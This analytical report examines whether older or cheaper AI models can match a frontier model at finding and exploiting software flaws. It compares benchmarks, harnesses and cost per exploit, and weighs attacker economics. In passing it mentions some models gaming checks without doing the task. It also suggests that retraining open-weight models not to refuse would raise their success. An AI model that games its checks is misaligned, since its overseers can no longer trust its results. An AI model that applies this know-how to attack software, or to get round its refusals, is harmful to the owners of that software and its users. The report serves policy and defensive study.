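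The study separates this advantage into parts. Its estimates imply that the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a task of average difficulty in at least two of five attempts. On tasks that a model could solve, the newest succeeded about 22 points more often per attempt and used about a quarter as many output tokens. Someone using the oldest model can make up for its lower reliability by running it more times, and can pay for the extra tokens. That may not be enough for the tasks it did not solve reliably in five long attempts, although it might have solved some of them by the fiftieth attempt.

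The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens. Here the oldest, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, did level off at a low number of steps, which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as the limit of what it could do. Mythos Preview levelled off near the end of the attack, and the three models released between them were still improving when they ran out of tokens.

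According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The contrast with the puzzles makes sense because a long attack requires a model to get through many stages in a row, and one stage it cannot pass makes the rest of the budget useless. The Last Ones is only one simulated network, though, and the researchers used a simple harness. They caution that a better harness might change the point at which a model's performance levels off.

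An invented example shows how different rates of improvement affect cost. Suppose an old model solves 10% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains three percentage points each time the tokens double, while a new one solves 20% and gains six. The old model needs about 10 million tokens to match what the new one does with 1 million. At AISI's average of $10 for 50 million tokens, that is $2 instead of 20 cents, a difference too small to deter anyone. With 50 million tokens, however, the new model solves 54% of tasks. If the old model kept improving at the same pace, it would need about 25 billion tokens per attempt to match that, at a cost of $5,000 instead of $10. The harder tasks would then be effort-limited for people with only the old model. If the old model levelled off on the way, as Sonnet 4.5 did on the simulated network, those people would be capability-limited.

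Testing with small budgets can therefore make an older model look less dangerous than it is and hide much of a newer model's lead. AISI estimated the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the frontier.

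### What the harness adds

A harness can improve results without a new model, sometimes by more than a new model would. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu et al., 2026) describes AgentFlow, a program that designs harnesses automatically. AgentFlow writes the whole harness as a short program that specifies the agents, each one's instructions and tools, and how they pass on results. After each trial, it uses signals from the target software to identify which part of the harness failed, then rewrites that part.

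Using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, AgentFlow raised the score on TerminalBench from 35.2% to 84.3%. Much of the initial weakness came from basic problems with tools and coordination rather than from the model. A summary of *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* attributes 28.8 points of the gain to better tools and coordination, 15.8 to specialised agents and retries, and only 4.5 to running several agents in parallel and merging their results.

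TerminalBench is not a hacking test, but Liu and colleagues also used AgentFlow to look for flaws in Google's Chrome browser, running it with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. It found ten zero-days. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker out of the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. This is strong evidence that a model anyone can download can find serious flaws in heavily defended software.

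*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search used 192 GPUs for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At the $4.50 per GPU-hour implied by Wei and colleagues' figures, that would cost roughly $145,000, or $14,500 per flaw. The true cost depends on the chips, but a well-funded group could afford this sort of sum, unlike a teenager. Finding a flaw also does not provide a working exploit for it.

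Smaller projects support the same conclusion. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes an open-source harness in which a central agent directs the search. The harness found new zero-days in widely used software with Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

Better harnesses seem to help weaker models most. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models either a bare request to look for vulnerabilities or detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions call one another. They scored each model by the number and severity of the flaws it found. With the instructions and map, scores rose 86% for Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model, 36% for the larger open-weight GLM-5.1, and 20% for Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model. The score for the frontier model, GPT-5.5, rose 2%, which is within the variation between runs. A strong model can probably work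 out the map by itself.

This harness narrowed the gap between models, whereas longer runs widened it on AISI's tasks. The results are compatible because a map or a debugger gives a weak model something it could not have produced, while extra time helps only a model that can use it well. Galea Curmi and Wilde saw an effect in the same direction on part of CyberGym, a public benchmark of known flaws, but their main comparison used a single codebase. It also counted flaws found, not exploits built, and building exploits may require more of the abilities that a map cannot supply.

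### When the harness does the work

Sometimes the model contributes almost nothing to a successful search. Riegler and colleagues built a C program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it, and searched it with agents running a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough for a laptop. The full pipeline, which also included pattern-matching rules, handwritten attack inputs, and a standard tool that detects memory errors, found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the rules and the handwritten inputs, the same model triggered none of the flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two of them and named the type of flaw correctly for only one. The inputs it generated included placeholder text and half-finished commands.

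The breakdown of this experiment's results suggests that nearly all the finds came from conventional tools set up by people who already knew the flaws. Rules and handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the one find that the researchers credited to the model duplicated something another component had already caught. The researchers had also refined the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws, and they say its perfect score does not measure how it would perform elsewhere. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a good harness makes even a tiny model dangerous, and it is a reason not to credit a model with everything its harness finds. It also cannot show whether a good harness lets a weak model match a strong one, because the researchers tested only one size of model.

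Conventional tools also mattered in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams built systems to find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. They found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and found another 18 that nobody had planted. A slide in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which only $82,000 went on language models. The programme manager, Andrew Carney, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, praised how teams combined the models with traditional code analysis.

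The average cost was about $152 per success, where a success could be a proof that a flaw was real, a patch, or a correct judgment of a bug report. The systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. Both the models and the harnesses had improved, and nobody ran the old harnesses with the new models, so we can't tell from the contest which mattered more. The contest did make good harnesses easier to get, because four teams published their systems as open source on the day of the results and the other three were due to follow. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, 2026) later reported that a single system found 36 of 40 flaws in the contest's C and C++ programs and 29 zero-days in other projects.

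A verifier may be the most valuable thing a harness can supply. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) studied commercial software whose source code is not public. Ordinary coding agents found flaws there almost as well as specialised ones, but struggled to prove that the flaws were real until the researchers gave them tools for inspecting and debugging the running program. Without those tools, users would have had to check many suspected flaws by hand. The project found 39 zero-days in Windows components and earned $203,000 in bounties.

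### Cheaper models with more time

For an attacker, the practical comparison is what different models achieve for the same money. XBOW, a company that automates security testing, measures this by running models in its own harness against versions of open-source web applications in which it had previously found real flaws. In most of these tests, the model can interact with the application only from outside, as many attackers do. XBOW concluded in *The Rise of Affordable Models* (July 2026) that Mythos was still stronger than the cheap models it tried, sometimes by a meaningful margin, but that someone with little money and plenty of time might do better by running a cheaper model for longer.

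A second post that month, XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, added xAI's newly released Grok 4.5 to the comparison. At about $1 per target, Grok 4.5 solved about 75% of the tasks, compared with 65% for its nearest rivals. With a few dollars it approached 90%, and it had the highest success rate at most budgets between $1 and $10. The open-weight GLM-5.2 began to produce results for less money below $1, and GPT-5.5 eventually did slightly better above $10. Grok used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5, so its advantage came mostly from its lower price.

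When XBOW instead gave each model the same number of steps, Mythos did better on short runs, but Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of the tasks, slightly more than Mythos. This suggests that withholding Mythos would have done little to stop attacks on flaws like these, because attackers could get the same results by running a cheaper service for longer.

But XBOW's choice of tasks favours that conclusion. XBOW had already found every flaw in the set, so the test leaves out flaws that its harness could not find with earlier models. Withholding a new model would matter most for those flaws. XBOW also notes that Mythos excels when it can read the source code, which most of these tests did not allow. Grok 4.5 was one day old when XBOW wrote about it, so its results show that a cheap new model can rival an expensive one, not that an old model can catch up by searching longer.

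### Where more search does not help

Repetition cannot help a model whose chance of success is zero. Riegler and colleagues' tiny model, working alone, would probably have gone on producing placeholder text for as long as anyone let it run. The attacker has to change something about each attempt, for example by adding a tool, giving the model a hint or training it further. A better harness can raise the chance of success per attempt from zero to a small one, and repeated attempts can then raise the overall chance.

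A hint about where to look can make search much more effective. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a harness that builds exploits for web applications and confirms them by their observed effects. The harness broke 4 of 25 applications without help, and 10 when it was given the location of the flaw. The patch for an n-day often reveals that location, so search should be more effective for n-days than for zero-days. Even with the location, the harness failed on 15 applications, and flaws that required logging in first or going through several steps remained difficult.

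Whoever has the newest model can also search longer. Project Glasswing's members could run Mythos Preview a thousand times just as easily as an attacker could run an older model that many times, and on AISI's tasks they would have gained more from each additional token than the attacker. The defender's advantage shrinks only if attackers spend far more on search than defenders do, or if the flaw is easy enough for both sides to find.

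Search helps least when feedback is poor. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to a set of very hard academic questions. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they were not. Without that feedback, nearly every run ended with the model repeating much the same answer. On a medical test, even using hundreds of times more tokens than usual barely improved results.

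With an unreliable verifier, searching for longer produces more false results as well as more real ones. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and its verifier wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000. About ten of every eleven accepted results will be false, and running the model for longer will not improve that ratio. Some models also find ways to pass a check without doing the task. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* notes that the developer of GLM-5.2 reported more of this behaviour than in the previous version.

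An attacker trying to crash a program or read a forbidden file on a private copy of a system gets quick, clear feedback. Feedback is much poorer on whether a bank's rules allow a certain transfer, whether an exploit will work on a victim's machine that differs from the test copy, or whether anyone has noticed the intrusion. The attacker may learn that the intrusion was noticed only when the defenders cut off access, and may not get a second attempt.

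## Could earlier models find and exploit the same flaws?

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, several groups tested models that were already commercially available or free to download on similar tasks. The older models could find many of the same flaws, sometimes for very little money. They were much worse at turning flaws into working exploits, particularly when the target had its normal defences on.

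### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

The first comparison used two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. One is a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets anyone on the internet take full control of certain file servers. The program copies more data into a space than the space can hold, which is a common kind of mistake. The other, the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. It is harder to spot because it depends on three conditions that look harmless separately.

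Fort extracted the function that contained each flaw and sent it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, in a single request and without tools. All eight identified the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as "robust".

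Two days later, after a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the patched FreeBSD function, three times each. GPT-OSS-120b correctly found nothing wrong every time. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Codestral once. The other three models reported a flaw in the patched code in every run. A model that reports a flaw in all code would also have flagged the original FreeBSD function. These models did more than flag it, since they described the mistake and estimated the size of the overflow, but a reader could not have told from their reports alone which code was vulnerable.

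Giving a model the function that contains the flaw removes most of the search. FreeBSD's core has about 35,000 files. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has to decide which files to read, work out how outside data reaches each one, and separate real flaws from code that only looks suspicious, without knowing whether there is anything to find.

False alarms matter much more in that situation. Suppose (the rates are invented) that 35 of the 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and that a model catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the clean files. This model would do very well when tested on the isolated function. Across all the files, though, it would produce 28 correct reports and about 1,750 false ones, so a person would have to read around 63 reports to find each real flaw.

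Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much this help matters. Semgrep gave five models a simple request to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times on the whole file containing each flaw and eight times on the function alone. The table shows the number of runs in which a model's main finding was the right flaw, even if the explanation was incomplete.

| Runs out of 8 | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
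|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | unclear |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The last DeepSeek figure is unclear because Semgrep's text doesn't match its score tables. The counts are also generous, since only four of the 40 runs on the OpenBSD function identified all three conditions, and in one of those four DeepSeek then concluded that the code was safe.

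In Semgrep's tests, GPT-5.4 picked out the FreeBSD flaw from the whole file in a quarter of its runs. Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming something else first. These results suggest that someone who can run many searches has better prospects than Semgrep's conclusion implies, which was that none of the models found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Eight failures in eight runs are also too few to rule out a success rate of 30%. Semgrep objected that AISLE had told its models how the OpenBSD flaw worked as well as where it was.

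Both companies sell security tools. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system around the model matters most. Semgrep sells code scanners, and it found that models are more accurate when conventional software first picks out suspicious code. Their results are still consistent with each other. Cheap models could recognise these flaws in April 2026, but they needed something to direct them to the relevant code.

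### Searching a whole codebase

A harness can direct a model's attention even when no one knows where the flaw is. For *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple harness that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. The model writes notes on what the file does, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own reports over several rounds to discard doubtful ones. It can search the rest of the code for a word or name, but it can't run anything.

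Fort first ran the harness on the complete 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, three times with each of six models. GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs, four other models found it in at least two, and Qwen3 32B found it in one. On the patched file, the 18 runs produced only one false alarm about this flaw. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired function all three times when Fort asked it directly, but it did not do so with the harness.

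Fort then scanned all of FreeBSD's core, about 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of reports. With help from coding assistants, he examined the 30 to 40 that the harness ranked highest, and several described real flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, a memory flaw about 26 years old. Using the model cost under $100 in total, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests.

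That figure leaves out the human review. The scan also doesn't quite show that a cheap model would have discovered Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, because Fort knew which flaw he was looking for when he tested the single file. In a real search, the report on it would also have had to rank near the top of several hundred. He does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and he says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws AISLE's full product found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

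AISLE's record with that product is better evidence about what earlier models could do. According to Fort, AISLE had found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. They included all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in one security release, some of which were more than 25 years old. AISLE used models from several companies, and Anthropic's did not consistently do best. The work began months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

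Mythos Preview still seems to find more flaws than earlier models. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, first used Opus 4.6 on the browser and fixed 22 security flaws. It then found 271 with Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, even though the newer model had to look for flaws the older one had missed. But the figures don't include the computing time spent on each search, and a longer search with Mythos Preview could explain part of the difference.

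In another Anthropic test, which did control the number of runs, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused. Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, against 595 for Mythos Preview. An attacker could make up that difference by running an older model a few more times. But only Mythos Preview reached the most serious grade, in which the attacker controls what the program does next, and it did so on ten targets.

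### The Firefox test

In Anthropic's best-known comparison, models had to write exploits for a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they search for flaws. In the original experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the task into a formal test. According to its system card, the test has 50 categories of crash and allows five attempts at each. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts (72%) and gained partial control in another 29.

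The table converts this into cost per success, assuming that every attempt uses the same number of tokens and that checking is free. An attempt with Opus 4.6 is assumed to cost $22, about what it cost in ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much. Because "several hundred" is vague, the table shows two possibilities for the older model.

| | Opus 4.6, if 2 of 250 | Opus 4.6, if 2 of 500 | Mythos Preview, 181 of 250 |
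|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 125 | 250 | 1.4 |
| Cost per attempt | $22 | $22 | $109 |
| Cost per success | about $2,700 | about $5,400 | about $150 |

The newer model is roughly 90 to 180 times as reliable but, on these assumptions, Opus 4.6's cost per success is only 18 to 36 times as high. A few thousand dollars would deter a casual attacker but would be a small expense for an organised one. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very rough because it rests on two successes. If there were 250 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.9%, which would put the cost per success between about $760 and $22,000.

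The average also doesn't show how much results varied between flaws. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. An attacker who wants any way into Firefox 147 can choose the easiest flaw and pay something like the price in the table. But Opus 4.6 may never succeed with the other three flaws, however many attempts it makes.

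Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two best flaws. After reading some of the runs, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had identified those flaws as promising, spent its effort on them and failed, and that it explored more widely once they were gone. If so, someone could improve an older model's results by telling it which flaws to avoid.

None of these exploits would have worked on an ordinary user's computer. The test included Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs from web pages, but left out the sandbox and other defences. A real attacker would need at least one more flaw to get through the sandbox.

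### A browser engine with its defences on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, with V8's internal sandbox and other defences on. Each model received a description of the flaw and the patch, and had three runs of up to 300 rounds at each flaw. Software graded how far each model got, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

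Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. With added prompts that urged it to keep going or to wrap up, it fully exploited 16. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21 when the two versions are combined. None of the eight public models fully exploited any flaw with the standard harness. GPT-5.5 did so once when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool, in a run that cost $17.80. A week later, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic mentioned a model on the test's public leaderboard that had fully exploited two flaws with a proprietary harness.

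Each public model had 123 runs with the standard harness, which is too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one of 1%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 123 times in a row 29% of the time, and 300 times in a row 5% of the time. The evidence for any single flaw is much weaker, because even a model that succeeds a third of the time would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

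The difference matters because a 1% success rate might be affordable. A run with Opus 4.7 cost about $30, so at that rate each exploit would cost about $3,000. Mythos Preview cost $204 per run. If it succeeded at its median rate, two of every three runs, on each of the 18 flaws it exploited, each exploit cost about $700. A score of 18 to zero is therefore compatible with Opus 4.7 costing only about four times as much per exploit.

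The point at which the public models stopped is better evidence of a real barrier. With the standard harness, Opus 4.7 gained some control inside V8's sandbox on 12 flaws and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16, but neither escaped it. GPT-5.5 escaped on two. Lee and Brumley argue that the models lacked the necessary reasoning, because failed runs did not usually reach the 300-round limit. Some had plenty of their budget left. This is a good reason to doubt that longer runs would have helped, but a weaker reason to doubt that many more attempts would. It also doesn't apply to a model working with a skilled person.

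A person guiding the model can make a difference. Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes using Opus 4.6 to attack the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The researcher supplied no exploitation techniques, but chose the flaws, stopped unproductive sessions and suggested better directions. After a week, 27 failed approaches and $2,283 in model costs, Opus 4.6 had produced a working chain of exploits that got through V8's sandbox. The work also took about 20 hours of the researcher's time. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that labour would have cost about $2,000, nearly as much as the model.

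Hacktron's target was nine major versions behind, and one of the two flaws was a sandbox escape that somebody had already published. These conditions made the target easier to exploit than a current browser, but they are common because many programs contain an old copy of Chrome.

### A wider range of software

The Firefox and V8 tests cover a narrow range of targets. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 real flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the source code and an input that triggered it, and had one attempt of up to two hours to develop an exploit. The researchers switched off the targets' standard defences for the main test, then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

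The paper gives the average cost of an attempt for every model except Mythos Preview. Multiplying that average by 898 and dividing by the model's number of successes gives its cost per success.

| Model | Exploits, defences off | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Exploits, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | not published | unknown | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | $259 | 21 |
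| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | $423 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | $1,303 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9.02 | $675 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | $3.40 | $436 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $6.39 | $1,435 | 0 |

An attacker in April 2026 could have used GPT-5.4, which managed a third as many exploits as Mythos Preview. The gap looks larger, at about tenfold, in Anthropic's usual comparison with Opus 4.6. Both earlier models fell further behind with defences on, when Mythos Preview produced 45 exploits, GPT-5.4 produced three and Opus 4.6 produced none. If attempts cost the same with defences on, GPT-5.4's three successes cost about $7,600 each. A criminal group could afford that, but it could not choose which three of the 898 flaws it would be able to exploit.

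Longer attempts barely helped Opus 4.6. When allowed six hours per flaw, it reached about 15 successes within the first half hour and added almost none after that, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours. The researchers did not test whether 20 separate attempts at each flaw would have done better.

Some of the failures had little to do with ability. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved fewer tasks, often because it stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. Its average attempt lasted 14 minutes. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The models might solve more tasks with a harness that made them persist, and an open-weight model might solve more if it were retrained not to refuse.

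Different models also succeeded on different flaws. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, including 56 that no other model solved. GPT-5.5, which came out after Mythos Preview, was the only other model to solve another 47. At least one of the other five models solved each of the remaining 54, so an attacker with all five would have matched only about a third of Mythos Preview's results, even with defences off.

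The comparison has some weaknesses. The benchmark's academic authors designed the comparison, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google staff are co-authors, and the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 results came from work with Anthropic. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues state that all models had identical prompts. The extra instructions probably do not explain a gap of this size, but nobody has measured their effect.

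### Easier targets

Before Mythos Preview, models could already write exploits for smaller or less protected software. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes an experiment with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025. Heelan, a security researcher, gave agents running these models a zero-day that an Opus 4.5 agent had found in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. He set six tasks with different modern defences and goals. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 completed every task, and Opus 4.5 completed all but two.

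Most tasks took less than an hour. Heelan limited each run to 30 million tokens, or about $30 with Opus 4.5, and raised the limit for the hardest task. GPT-5.2 solved that task in just over three hours for about $50, or $150 including the other parallel runs. As the tasks got harder, he could keep finding solutions by spending more, and his budget became the limit before the models' ability did.

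Heelan cautions that QuickJS has less than a tenth as much code as the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at most a tenth as complex. This probably explains why Opus 4.5 did well in his experiment while its successor, Opus 4.6, nearly always failed on Firefox. Many products that people rely on are closer to QuickJS than to Chrome. Heelan was almost certain that either model he tested could produce working exploits for a large number of internet routers and cameras in under a week, though he had not tried it.

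An earlier model also exploited the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. On 29 March 2026, three days after FreeBSD published its advisory on the flaw, the security firm Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for it. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude produced two working exploits in about four hours of work, spread over eight hours. Carlini and colleagues appear to be referring to this work when they note that Opus 4.6 exploited the flaw with human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need.

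That month, Calif used Opus 4.6 to search FreeBSD and got 39 confirmed findings, according to its *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, published in August. Three of them became exploits that gave full control of a machine over the network. So before Anthropic's announcement, a person working with a public model could already find and exploit serious flaws in a major operating system. FreeBSD was an easier target than most because it lacked a standard defence that makes exploits harder to write by randomising where the system's core sits in memory.

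The results on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, are similar. For its SCONE-bench test, Anthropic used 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Each model had eight attempts to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took $35 million and was the only model to exploit all 12. The next best model took about $20 million, more than half as much, and much of the difference came from two contracts. An attacker can tell for certain whether an exploit works by checking whether the money moved, and has good reason to pay for more than eight attempts.

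### Which stages were out of reach?

The results allow a rough sorting of what someone could do in April 2026 with the models then on sale.

| Task | Main limit in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in the right function | Almost none; it cost cents |
| Finding memory flaws across a large codebase | The labour of checking reports |
| Exploiting small programs, or larger ones with weak or outdated defences | Effort: from about $30 to a few thousand dollars, sometimes with hours of skilled help |
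| Exploiting current browsers and operating systems with defences on, without an expert | Capability, for most flaws |

Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did little to stop attackers from finding flaws. It did more to limit exploits for smaller and weaker targets, by keeping the price of those exploits from falling. The last row has the strongest evidence of a real capability limit, because several independent signs agree: Opus 4.6 stopped improving after half an hour, most public models could not escape V8's sandbox, and hardly any of their exploits worked against the normal defences. Earlier models might still have a small chance of success on many of these flaws, and nobody has published a test with the thousands of attempts per flaw needed to rule that out.

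The situation in the last row began to change within weeks. By May, GPT-5.5 had written 21 exploits in ExploitGym that worked with defences on. With defences off, it exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, while Mythos Preview exploited 12. But the researchers had special access without OpenAI's safety filters. With the filters on and the researchers' ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. By September, OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating for cyber capability. For anyone who can use such a model without its safeguards, attacks that were limited by capability in April are now limited by cost.

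## Are attackers held back by skill or by effort?

How much harm a model adds by making exploits easier to build depends on what limited attackers before they had it. Some may lack the skill, others may think the work isn't worth it, and many may already have all the exploits they need. Evidence about ordinary cybercrime suggests that effort matters more than skill for most attackers, and that already having enough exploits may matter as much as either.

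### Attackers ignore most known flaws

Attackers exploited barely 1% of the more than 48,000 vulnerabilities made public in 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). That equals 1.4% of the number published in those months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Older estimates collected in *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) range from 2.6% to about 6%.

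The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is falling because people are finding flaws much faster than attackers are exploiting them. VulnCheck reports that publications rose 45% from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Later figures show faster growth in both publications and exploited flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's research unit Talos found in October that publications had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one of them.

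These lists are incomplete because they include a flaw only after someone notices an attack. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against decoy machines it runs, and only 12 of those 61 were on the government's list. Attackers have also had little time to exploit recent flaws. And the lists count flaws, so an exploit that hits 10,000 companies counts the same as one that hits a single company.

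A shortage of exploit code does not explain why attackers ignore so many flaws. VulnCheck found code that purported to exploit 10,480 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025. During the year, it added about 420 of those vulnerabilities to its list of exploited flaws, so code existed for roughly 25 times as many flaws as attackers were known to use. Much of that code is worthless, and in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher describes fake AI-written exploits as common for well-known flaws. But even if code worked for only one flaw in five, attackers would have had working code for about five times as many flaws as they were known to use. Some of that code would have been unreliable or aimed at programs that hardly anyone runs.

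Forecasters have trouble telling which flaws attackers will choose. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 1,226 entries on the government's list of exploited flaws and found that fewer than 20% had ever been given a chance above one half before they were listed. False alarms are common too. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites a result that more than 80% of the flaws flagged as likely targets are never exploited. A flaw's technical details may be a poor guide because attackers' choices also depend on what they already have and whom they want to reach.

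### Attacks have to pay on average

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm each year, despite widespread bad security habits. An attacker who targets everyone has to make a profit across all their attempts. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that customer's bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

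Suppose (the figures are invented) that finding each name takes $2 of labour and one name in 10,000 opens an account holding $1,000. An attacker who tries a million people spends $2 million to steal $100,000. If software can find each name for a cent, the cost falls to $10,000 and the attacker makes a profit of $90,000.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks that take about the same effort however many people they reach from attacks that take work for each victim. Attackers who use the second kind must be able to identify people who are worth much more than average. A model that does the work for each victim cheaply removes much of this constraint. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI raises the risk in several kinds of attack. It finds the largest increase from current models in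 a phishing scenario, where they help to research people and write personal emails. The estimates came from language models standing in for experts, so they are weak evidence of how large the increase is. But older models do these tasks well, and withholding a model that is better at writing exploits would not make them harder.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, apply similar reasoning to exploits. Building an exploit is a large one-off cost, and reusing it costs very little. As people patch, the exploit reaches fewer machines. An attacker therefore does best to keep using it until the income has fallen far enough to justify building another. In their model, the best time to switch is

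T = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ))

Here C is the cost of building the new exploit, r is the income from each compromised machine, M is the number of extra machines the new exploit reaches, λ is the rate at which people patch, and δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait grows with the exploit's cost and shrinks with the number of extra machines it reaches. If it reaches no extra machines, each tenfold cut in cost shortens the wait by the same amount, until the attacker has no reason to wait. Most security advice assumes an attacker who exploits every available flaw, which in this model is the special case where new exploits cost almost nothing.

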